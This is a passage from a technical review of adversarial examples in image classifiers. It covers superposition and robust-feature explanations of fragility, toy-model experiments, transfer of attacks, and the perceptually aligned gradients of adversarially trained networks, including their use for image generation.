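| $D_{\text{det}}$ | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

Leaked robust features could explain the $D_{\text{rand}}$ network's scores but not those of the $D_{\text{det}}$ network, which beat guessing on the robust filters' images by only one to four percentage points. In a similar experiment on a nine-class version of ImageNet, the gap was larger, with scores of 22% to 24% compared with 11% for guessing.

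Springer and colleagues write that accuracy falls as the filter becomes more robust, but in their CIFAR-10 results it stays roughly level beyond a budget of 1/16. This plateau helps their case, because if the networks were using artefacts that a weak filter had let through, a more robust filter should have removed more of them and lowered the accuracy.

Entanglement refines the data-feature account, since the patterns are still in the photographs and still predict the label. But it weakens the suggestion that networks detect something alien to people. A person also uses a dog's nose to recognise a dog, but wouldn't accept a faint trace of its texture on a picture of a ship as evidence of a dog.

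### Attacks built from slightly robust models

In the top row of the table, the standard network surprisingly did much better on images rebuilt with a slightly robust filter (79.9%) than on images rebuilt with another standard network (58.3%). Springer and colleagues' explanation is that many small parts of an image predict its class equally well, so standard networks may learn different ones. One may learn the texture of a dog's nose and another its whiskers, while a slightly robust network has to rely on larger patterns that contain both.

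This would also explain why their attacks transferred better from slightly robust networks, since such attacks have to change more of the pattern and are more likely to hit the parts that another network uses. With an L2 budget of 2, the gain was small when the attack only had to cause some error. When the attack had to make the other network output a chosen class, attacks made on a standard network mostly failed, while those made on a network trained with a budget of about 1/16 succeeded far more often.

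Slight adversarial training might also improve transfer for a different reason. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs, which exploit quirks of one network, tend to need only very small perturbations, so training against small perturbations may remove many of them. PGD would then more often end at a pattern that networks share, whether or not that pattern was part of something larger. The transfer experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

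### More features than dimensions

This view attributes fragility to how a network represents features internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" for a property of the input, such as fur or a curve facing left, that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's values. The property need not predict the label. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more if they overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call this superposition.

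Suppose a layer with two values stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer holds the vector $h = a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + a_3w_3$. A later layer reads the strength of feature 1 by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

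$$w_1 \cdot h = a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference, which does no harm when features rarely occur together. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are $-0.5$, $1$ and $-0.5$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 0, 1 and 0. The layer therefore recovers the strengths of all three features exactly, even though it stores them in two dimensions.

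If an input has none of the three features and an attacker lowers features 2 and 3 by 0.1 each, the layer holds $-0.1\,w_2 - 0.1\,w_3 = (0.1, 0)$. Feature 1 at strength 0.1 would produce the same vector, so later layers compute the same output in both cases. If the attacker also raises feature 1 by 0.1, the reading is 0.2, twice what the attacker could achieve with the same budget if each feature had its own dimension.

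The effect grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. When 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, a typical overlap between two directions is about 0.2. Shifting 99 of the features by just 0.01 each, in whichever direction adds to the error, can falsely raise the reading of the remaining feature by about 0.2. Shifting that feature itself by 0.01 raises its reading by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same adding-up of small changes in linear models, and the overlaps between features explain where the many small weights come from.

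### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input, because overlap causes less error when features are rare. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length. Ordinary gradient attacks often failed because the ReLUs were off most of the time and passed on no gradient, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each output feature and used the most harmful one.

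Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for such a network even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

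Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using a standard gradient attack with a little added noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features form pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the same networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. After this training, the networks stored fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity and were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others at the same level of superposition.

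Reconstruction has no classes, so a "successful attack" in these experiments only means a larger error. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues instead designed a classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, first titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Each input lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with only $m$ dimensions. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the true class after every attack and count only the attacks that changed the network's answer but not the true class.

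For a linear network, the change that does most to favour class $t$ over class $s$ has a simple formula:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attack therefore changes the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class's direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$. PGD's perturbations matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the gradient that PGD follows in a linear network is built from exactly these vectors.

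Their experiments that varied crowding are better evidence. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so crowding mattered more than the number of classes. When they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

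The same task offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. A network can arrange seven classes in two dimensions in many ways. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When evidence for certain pairs of classes often appeared together, attacks transferred 33% of the time. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, almost every network arranged them the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

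Attacks on the uncorrelated task and on the ring exploit the same fault, overlap between sound features. The usual tests would still make the first look like a bug peculiar to one network and the second like a feature of the data.

### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output, to test whether overlap between classes shapes attacks on photographs. They measured how much each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". They then compared these changes with the overlaps between the classes' output weights. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

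Part of the 0.89 correlation may be due to geometry, because an attack that can move only in two dimensions has little freedom in how it affects the other classes. The researchers also found high correlations without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, cut the number of dimensions a network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

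However, a correlation of this kind describes the form of an attack and doesn't show that overlap is why the attack succeeds. Accuracy under attack is the more direct measure:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Unmodified images | L-infinity budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the narrow layer does not cause fragility just by reducing the network's capacity. But the figures also count against their own account, because giving every class its own dimension removed most of the overlap and left the network about as easy to fool. The two-dimensional network kept a fifth of its accuracy under attack, and the ten-dimensional one kept less than a sixth. Overlap between classes at the output is evidently not the main weakness of these networks. Overlap between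 features in earlier layers could still be the main weakness, but measuring it requires a way to find the features.

Gorton and Lewis tried to measure superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, which ideally correspond to the layer's features. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With a fixed number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the layers of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network ignores many faint patterns, so its layers may hold less information, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the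 remaining features overlap.

They also counted the dictionary directions that each image activates. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, as one would expect if attacks work by nudging many features at once. But images from one-step gradient attacks activated only 128, even though these attacks also fool standard networks, although less reliably. If the extra active features were what fools a network, one-step attacks should have activated more of them.

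### Why robust training might reduce superposition

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026), an independent researcher, proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store. This explanation connects the superposition account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy network of 100 features in 20 dimensions, at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the standard one, shrinking their weights almost to zero.

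Elimadi tested which features an adversarially trained network drops, using data with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) to represent robust features and 70 faint ones (multiplied by 0.2) to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

Elimadi proposes two mechanisms. First, an attack that flips a non-robust feature directly adds to the reconstruction error, which a network can avoid by not representing the feature. Second, the dropped features interfered with the others by overlapping with them in ways that create false readings, while the kept features tended to form opposite pairs.

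The result is weaker evidence about photographs than the exact match suggests. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, which for this data is five to eight times the full strength of a faint feature, so an attacker could overwhelm any faint feature. A faint feature also contributes about 900 times less to the squared error than a strong one, so dropping it barely increases the error. Almost any training method that penalises sensitivity would also drop the faint features. Elimadi also selected the four sparsity levels because the effect appears there.

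The evidence for the interference mechanism is even weaker. The printed formula compares the network's 20 dimensions with each other instead of its 100 features. Also, once a feature's weights have shrunk almost to zero, their direction may mean very little.

If the direct mechanism is right, adversarial training removes fragile features, and superposition falls as a by-product. Finding less superposition in a robust network would then not show that superposition had caused the fragility.

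*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures how many neurons a layer would need to carry the same features without interference. It does this by applying Shannon entropy, a standard measure of information, to the output of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, even as robustness improved. This contradicts the simple prediction that robust networks always store fewer features, although the measure depends on how well the autoencoder finds them.

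### Residue that training leaves in the weights

Features may also mix when a network has enough capacity to store them separately. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied how gradient descent changes the weights of a network with one hidden layer, using data where each input contains only a few of many possible patterns. After standard training, a neuron responds mainly to the patterns it should detect, but its weights also contain what they call small dense mixtures, which make it respond slightly to a great many other patterns.

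Suppose there are 3,000 patterns, and each image contains about 30 of them. A neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ on each of the others. On a clean image, the contributions from the other patterns partly cancel and add only about 0.05 to the neuron's output. An attacker who shifts every pattern by 0.02, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, adds about 0.6. The small weights hardly affect accuracy on clean images, so standard training puts little pressure on the network to remove them. Adversarial training puts more pressure on the network to do so, because the small weights dominate the loss under attack.

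Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for certain classification tasks, standard training produces a network that is accurate but fragile to perturbations of a certain size, and that adversarial training makes the same kind of network robust to perturbations of that size. A summary published by Microsoft describes the finding as provisional. Natural images have much more structure than sparsity alone, so the mixtures in real networks may not be just meaningless residue. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks.

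The theorem gives a mechanism for the contaminated features that Goh described, in which an attack exploits a useless component mixed into a sound one. Unlike a network in superposition, which must give up features or gain capacity to become robust, a network with residue can keep all its features and become robust by removing the residue.

### Where the predictions differ

In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, even the best possible classifier is fragile, so more room for features or cleaner weights would not reduce the fragility. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, enough room removes the fragility, because the label is defined by evidence that an attack can't fake without changing the true class. Each toy model builds in its own cause of fragility, so neither shows which cause dominates in photographs. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary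 for fragility. In their view, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the answer.

The relabelled datasets are harder for the storage account to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from them because attacks contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". In the three-feature example, an attack towards feature 1 raises it and lowers the other two by half as much, so a network trained on attacked inputs with random labels could learn that feature 1 goes with label 1. But this is robust-feature leakage, and in $D_{\text{det}}$ the much stronger visible content would outweigh it. The interference itself doesn't help on clean images, where the other features carry no information about feature 1. If the attacks only combined a few sound, visible features that overlap,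 training on $D_{\text{det}}$ should therefore fail, but Ilyas and colleagues found that it succeeds. The explanation works if the useful circuits detect many faint patterns that predict the class, but it then includes the data-feature account.

Stevinson and colleagues' task would allow a direct check, because overlap between features is its only source of fragility. A network trained on attacked inputs from that task, with each label shifted by a fixed amount from the true class, should do no better than chance on clean inputs. If it did better, $D_{\text{det}}$ would no longer be evidence against interference as the main cause.

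Researchers have not yet changed superposition directly in real networks. In toy networks, they have varied superposition and watched robustness change, and varied robustness and watched superposition change. In image classifiers, they have widened or narrowed the last layer, which hardly affected accuracy under attack. They have also compared robust networks with standard ones, but this can't show whether a difference in superposition is a cause of robustness or a by-product. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for controlling superposition throughout a real network. With one, researchers could reduce the overlap between features in every layer while keeping the network's predictive patterns the same, and then attack it. The storage account predicts that the network would become more robust without losing accuracy, while the data-feature account predicts that it would stay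 fragile for as long as it used those patterns.

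## What the input gradients of robust models look like

Almost all the evidence so far about the four accounts has come from measuring accuracy. Input gradients displayed as images provide another kind. An ordinary network's gradients look like static, while a robust network's roughly trace the object in the photograph. An attacker who follows a robust network's gradient far enough turns that object into something else.

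### From a gradient to a picture

Gradient entries are very small and can be negative, so they have to be converted before they can be displayed as an image. Tsipras and colleagues, who drew attention to the effect in 2018, clipped every entry to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled the entries to run from 0 to 1. If the entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.002, an entry of zero becomes 0.5, an entry of 0.003 becomes 0.75, and anything above 0.006 becomes 1. For handwritten digits, they coloured positive areas blue and negative areas red.

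Tsipras and colleagues saw no coherent pattern in the gradients of standard networks. In the gradients of adversarially trained networks, the large values followed features such as the edges of the object. They only clipped and rescaled the gradients, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything readable from a standard network. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that others had seen similar effects before. Ross and Doshi-Velez had obtained more readable gradients for digits and letters by penalising large gradients during training, and Goodfellow had noticed in 2015 that attacks on one older type of digit classifier resemble the target digit.

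Rescaling discards the size of the gradient, so a large gradient and a small one look equally bright. The pictures also can't show that a standard network's gradient is meaningless, because the perturbations in $D_{\text{rand}}$ and $D_{\text{det}}$ came from such gradients and carried information about classes.

### Following the gradient a long way

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so researchers study larger ones by running PGD with a budget far larger than the one used in training and looking at the final image. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks for Restricted ImageNet with an L2 budget of 1 and ran this test with a budget of 40, which is about 0.1 per pixel value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image. For CIFAR-10, the two budgets were 0.314 and 4.7. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is an L2 distance of about 14 from the average image, so a budget of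 4.7 is enough to change parts of a picture substantially but not to replace it with any other photograph.

Attacking a standard network produced a grainy version of the original, while attacking a robust network with the same budget produced features of another class. A person could often take the robust network's result for a picture of that class. Blending the original with this image in varying proportions also gave plausible intermediate pictures.

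Some networks trained on robust datasets had withstood PGD only because their gradients had vanished. In this test, the gradients lead steadily to recognisable images, so Tsipras and colleagues argue that gradients useless to an attacker are less likely to explain the robustness of the networks tested here. They describe their experiments as "only exploratory".

### Generating and repairing images

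A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the test into a general tool. They trained one robust ResNet-50 per dataset and did everything else by changing pixels to raise a class score. To generate an image of class $y$, they solved

$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y),$$

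with PGD. The starting image $x_0$ is random, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ as the real photographs of the class. It is a blur with roughly the colours and layout typical of the class, so part of the finished picture comes from the seed. The gradient has to supply the rest. The ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate, yet it produced recognisable images of many kinds of object.

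They measured quality in two ways, both of which rely on Inception, a standard image classifier. The Inception Score is

$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)\right),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that Inception gives class $c$ for image $x$, $p(c)$ is its average over all the generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the mean and covariance of Inception's internal values on generated images with those on real ones, and lower is better. BigGAN was the best image generator of the time.

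| Images | CIFAR-10, Inception Score | ImageNet, Inception Score | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a far worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score may be inflated because their images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples transfer between networks, so the images may make the Inception network confident whether or not they look right. This is plausible, since most of Nakkiran's PGD examples with a large L2 budget also fooled a new network. The resolutions also differ (224 pixels across for the robust classifier and 256 for BigGAN), and BigGAN's Inception Score drops to 166.5 at 128 pixels. The FID is probably the more reliable of the two scores.

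The same method repairs images. To fill in a missing region, Santurkar and colleagues raised the score of the correct class while penalising changes outside the region. Most of the results looked much like the original, and the failures were still plausible pictures. For super-resolution, they enlarged a small image crudely and then raised the score of its class while allowing only small changes to the enlarged image. On Restricted ImageNet images shrunk eightfold, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge pictures. The difference is statistically clear but means only about 5% less squared error. The robust method's main advantage is that the parts of the picture relevant to the class look sharper.

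If we use a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras to turn an image of one into the other, stripes should appear or disappear. This happened with an L2-robust classifier, but Santurkar and colleagues found cases with L-infinity-robust ones where the background changed instead of the animal. They suggest that a model can solve an overly simple task by relying on backgrounds. Robust training evidently guarantees only that altering the features a network uses takes a visible change to the image, not that those features belong to the object.

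### Recovering an image from its representation

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) looked beyond class scores to a network's representation of an image, meaning the values in its last hidden layer. They used the procedure that produced the robust dataset, which adjusts a source image until its representation matches that of a target image. With a standard network, the result still looked like the source, as in Ilyas and colleagues' control dataset, but with a robust network it looked like the target, whichever source image they used.

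They then limited how far the image could move from the source. A small change brought the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's representations stayed apart until the permitted change was much larger than the budget used in training. This suggests that adversarial training did more than flatten the network's response immediately around each photograph, since flattening alone should have left the representation easy to match just outside the budget.

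The recovery also worked for images from classes missing from the training set, and even for structured random patterns. A robust network trained on nine broad classes of animal therefore stores a good deal about pictures in general. The recovered images look right, but gradient descent from a few starting points finds only some of the images that match a representation, so strange-looking matches may also exist.

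Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted images to maximise single values of the representation. With standard networks, the results were mostly meaningless to people, but with robust networks, maximising a given value produced a consistent, recognisable pattern from different starting images, including noise. The same pattern appeared in the test photographs for which that value was highest, which suggests that it was not an artefact of the optimisation.

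### From fixed classes to text prompts

Later work has extended these results to more flexible models and combined robust classifiers with dedicated image generators. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, so one can change an image to raise its score for any text, not only for a class on a fixed list. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that adversarially trained versions of CLIP's image network have the generative properties of robust classifiers. Optimizing an image to match a target's representation gives different images from different random starts. Some are mirror images of the target, but they preserve its content. The same approach produces images from arbitrary text.

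Standard networks can also produce recognisable pictures, so the pictures alone do not prove that a network is robust. Researchers had long obtained them from standard networks by adding penalties or restricting the images that the optimisation could reach. The 2019 results stand out because they needed only plain gradient steps. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) follows the older approach and generates images of many subjects and styles from discriminative models, which learn to tell images apart rather than produce them. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) also works without a separate generator. It recasts CLIP as an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number that is low for plausible images.

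Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) starts from noise, uses an adversarial attack to turn it into an image of a given class, and then lowers the image's energy. On CIFAR-10 this improved the Inception Score and the FID over a robust classifier alone. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains one model to give clean, attacked and generated images similar energies, with the aim of making it accurate, robust and able to generate images.

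A robust classifier can also steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in stages. At each stage, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the desired class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) also uses an adversarially trained classifier for guidance, and gives a reason to distrust ordinary classifiers, whose gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting their loss or accuracy. For instance, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of every score but none of the probabilities. Adversarial training doesn't prevent that alteration, because the loss under attack depends only on the probabilities, but it does limit how steeply the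 probabilities can change near a photograph.

The clearest advance since 2019 is the move from a fixed list of classes to free text. In the hybrid systems, the generator handles what the robust classifier did worst, which was matching the overall distribution of real images. Progress in quality is harder to judge from published scores, because Inception Score and FID depend on the dataset and resolution, and the 2019 figures came from models that generated one class at a time.

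### Other ways to make a model robust

The aligned gradients might have been a by-product of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a different route to robustness. A smoothed classifier doesn't classify an image directly. It averages the output of a base network $f$ over many copies of the image with random noise added:

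$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\epsilon)\right].$$

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the average barely moves. This gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes are $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change with an L2 length below

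$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so in practice it comes from a sample of noisy copies and the guarantee holds with high probability.

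Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with random noise added, using no adversarial examples. They ran targeted PGD on the smoothed version with an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Features of the target class appeared, much as they do with an adversarially trained network, but the generated images often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, came out as several overlapping dishes. More noise made the images more coherent. With $\sigma = 1$ the attack tended to produce a single instance of the object, while with $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered fragments across the image.

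So aligned gradients don't depend on adversarial training. This experiment shows less clearly whether robustness itself is responsible, because averaging gradients over noisy copies is also known to clean up the gradient pictures of ordinary networks. Methods that compute the gradient without averaging, such as training with a penalty on large gradients, provide better evidence, and later measurements of them found the same result.

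The effect also appears outside object classification. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports it in networks that outline the objects in a scene. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of a face. This is a privacy risk because an attacker can follow such gradients to reconstruct what a person in the training data looks like.

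### Measuring alignment

Most of these findings rest on researchers judging images by eye. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* pointed this out in 2020 and called for a proper study of robust models that takes human perception into account. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) still judged alignment by eye. They explained that a formula for alignment is hard to find because there are countless ways to make a photograph look more like a cat, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with.

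The term "perceptually aligned gradients" covers several properties. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes single gradients that highlight relevant parts of an image, the ability to generate images by following gradients for many steps, and the sharper pictures that come from averaging gradients over noise. A model might do well on one and badly on another.

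An early numerical measure comes from *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). It compares the gradient of the winning class score $\Psi$ with the image itself:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}.$$

For a linear classifier without a constant term, $\alpha$ equals the distance to the decision boundary. The three-pixel classifier from the background section has a score of 0.5 for its "cat" picture and a weight vector of length 3.74, so $\alpha$ is 0.13, which is also the length of the smallest L2 change that flips the answer. For deep networks the relationship is only approximate, and it weakens as the network becomes less linear.

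The linear case also shows the flaw in the measure. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so a high value comes from a large score, even though the gradient shows nothing about the particular image. A model whose score was half the sum of the squared pixel values would have a gradient identical to the image, and would reach the highest possible $\alpha$ without distinguishing any objects.

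Srinivas and colleagues instead compared classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model. The diffusion model estimates the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)$, which is the direction that makes an image more probable as a picture of class $y$. The estimate is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, where $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image $x$ with noise of size $\sigma$. They measured how similar this estimate looked to a classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a metric based on the internal values of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

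On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18s with three kinds of robust training, at many strengths and from ten random starts. As robustness increased, the similarity rose, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Very robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment, and the same decline appeared on a small-image version of ImageNet.

The comparison is still indirect. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x\log p(x),$$

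so an ideal classifier's gradient lacks whatever makes an image more natural in general, such as a better-focused background, while the diffusion score includes it. Srinivas and colleagues accept that the score is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier. LPIPS adds a further uncertainty, because it agrees well with people's judgements about ordinary images, but a gradient picture is a very different kind of image.

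*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) looks beyond a few optimised pictures to the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. It estimates the dimension of that set and relates the dimension to robust accuracy. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly. A picture made by maximising a class score may therefore be a caricature, more typical of the class by the network's measure than any photograph.

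### Whether gradients mark the pixels a model uses

People often read a gradient picture as an explanation, taking the bright pixels to be the ones that mattered. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested that reading without relying on how the pictures look. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size and made two datasets, one keeping only the top fraction $k$ of pixels and the other only the bottom fraction. Then they trained a new network on each and subtracted the bottom-pixel accuracy from the top-pixel accuracy. The difference, which they call DiffROAR, should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels, and about zero if the ranking is random.

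For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the $k\%$ of pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than the $k\%$ with the smallest whenever $k$ was below 40. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative on all four datasets tested, and a larger perturbation budget during training widened the gap. The pixels with the largest gradients were also more informative for one standard network, a simple one trained on house numbers.

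DiffROAR measures how useful the kept pixels are to a new network, which may use them differently from the original. The pattern of blanked pixels could also reveal the class, especially if a robust gradient outlines the object. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the pixels that determine the class are known. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square almost never changed their predictions, so both used only the digit. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, but the standard networks' gradients also highlighted the square.

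This seems to happen because the digit could appear in either place. When Shah and colleagues always put it at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that, for a simplified version of the task and a very wide network with one hidden layer, an optimal classifier can have equally large gradients everywhere the signal might appear and zero gradients where it never does.

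In these cases, the standard gradient correctly measures how the output would respond to a change in the image, and the network would respond to traces of a digit in the other block. But the gradient may not show what the network used to classify the image. On BlockMNIST, networks classified by the shape of the digit even though their gradients highlighted the other block. The static in an ordinary network's gradient is therefore poor evidence that the network classifies photographs by something like static.

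## Why robust training aligns gradients

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how robust training makes input gradients, which ordinarily look like noise, form recognisable patterns. They disagree about what the apparent noise is. It could be useful information that people can't read, or it could be sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs, which remains because standard training doesn't penalise it.

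### Two classes with normal distributions

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a case simple enough for exact formulas. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. Standard training here means maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and covariance that make the data most probable. The resulting classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its input gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

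Suppose the class means are plus and minus $(1, 0.3)$ and the two coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01. The first coordinate alone gives 84% accuracy, while the second alone gives 99.9% because its class means are three standard deviations from zero. The second is also more fragile, because an attacker can cancel its evidence by shifting it by only 0.3 on average.

The first theorem concerns an attacker who may make any change $\delta$ but pays a price $C$ for its squared length. (The printed theorem charges for the length itself, but the proof uses the square.) Apart from a constant factor, the attack raises the loss of the standard solution by

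$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\Sigma - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C = 200$, the example gives 3.01, while two equal variances of 0.505 would give 0.04. The cause is the one Goh identified for linear features, a direction along which the data hardly vary.

The second theorem describes training against an attacker with an L2 budget. The learned mean stays correct, but the learned covariance becomes

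$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The result holds for budgets below some limit, and for a slightly simplified attacker who only has to respect the budget on average. For $1/\lambda = 0.1$, which corresponds to attacks with a typical length of 0.29, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137. The robust classifier treats the second coordinate as almost 14 times more variable than it is, and therefore gives it less weight.

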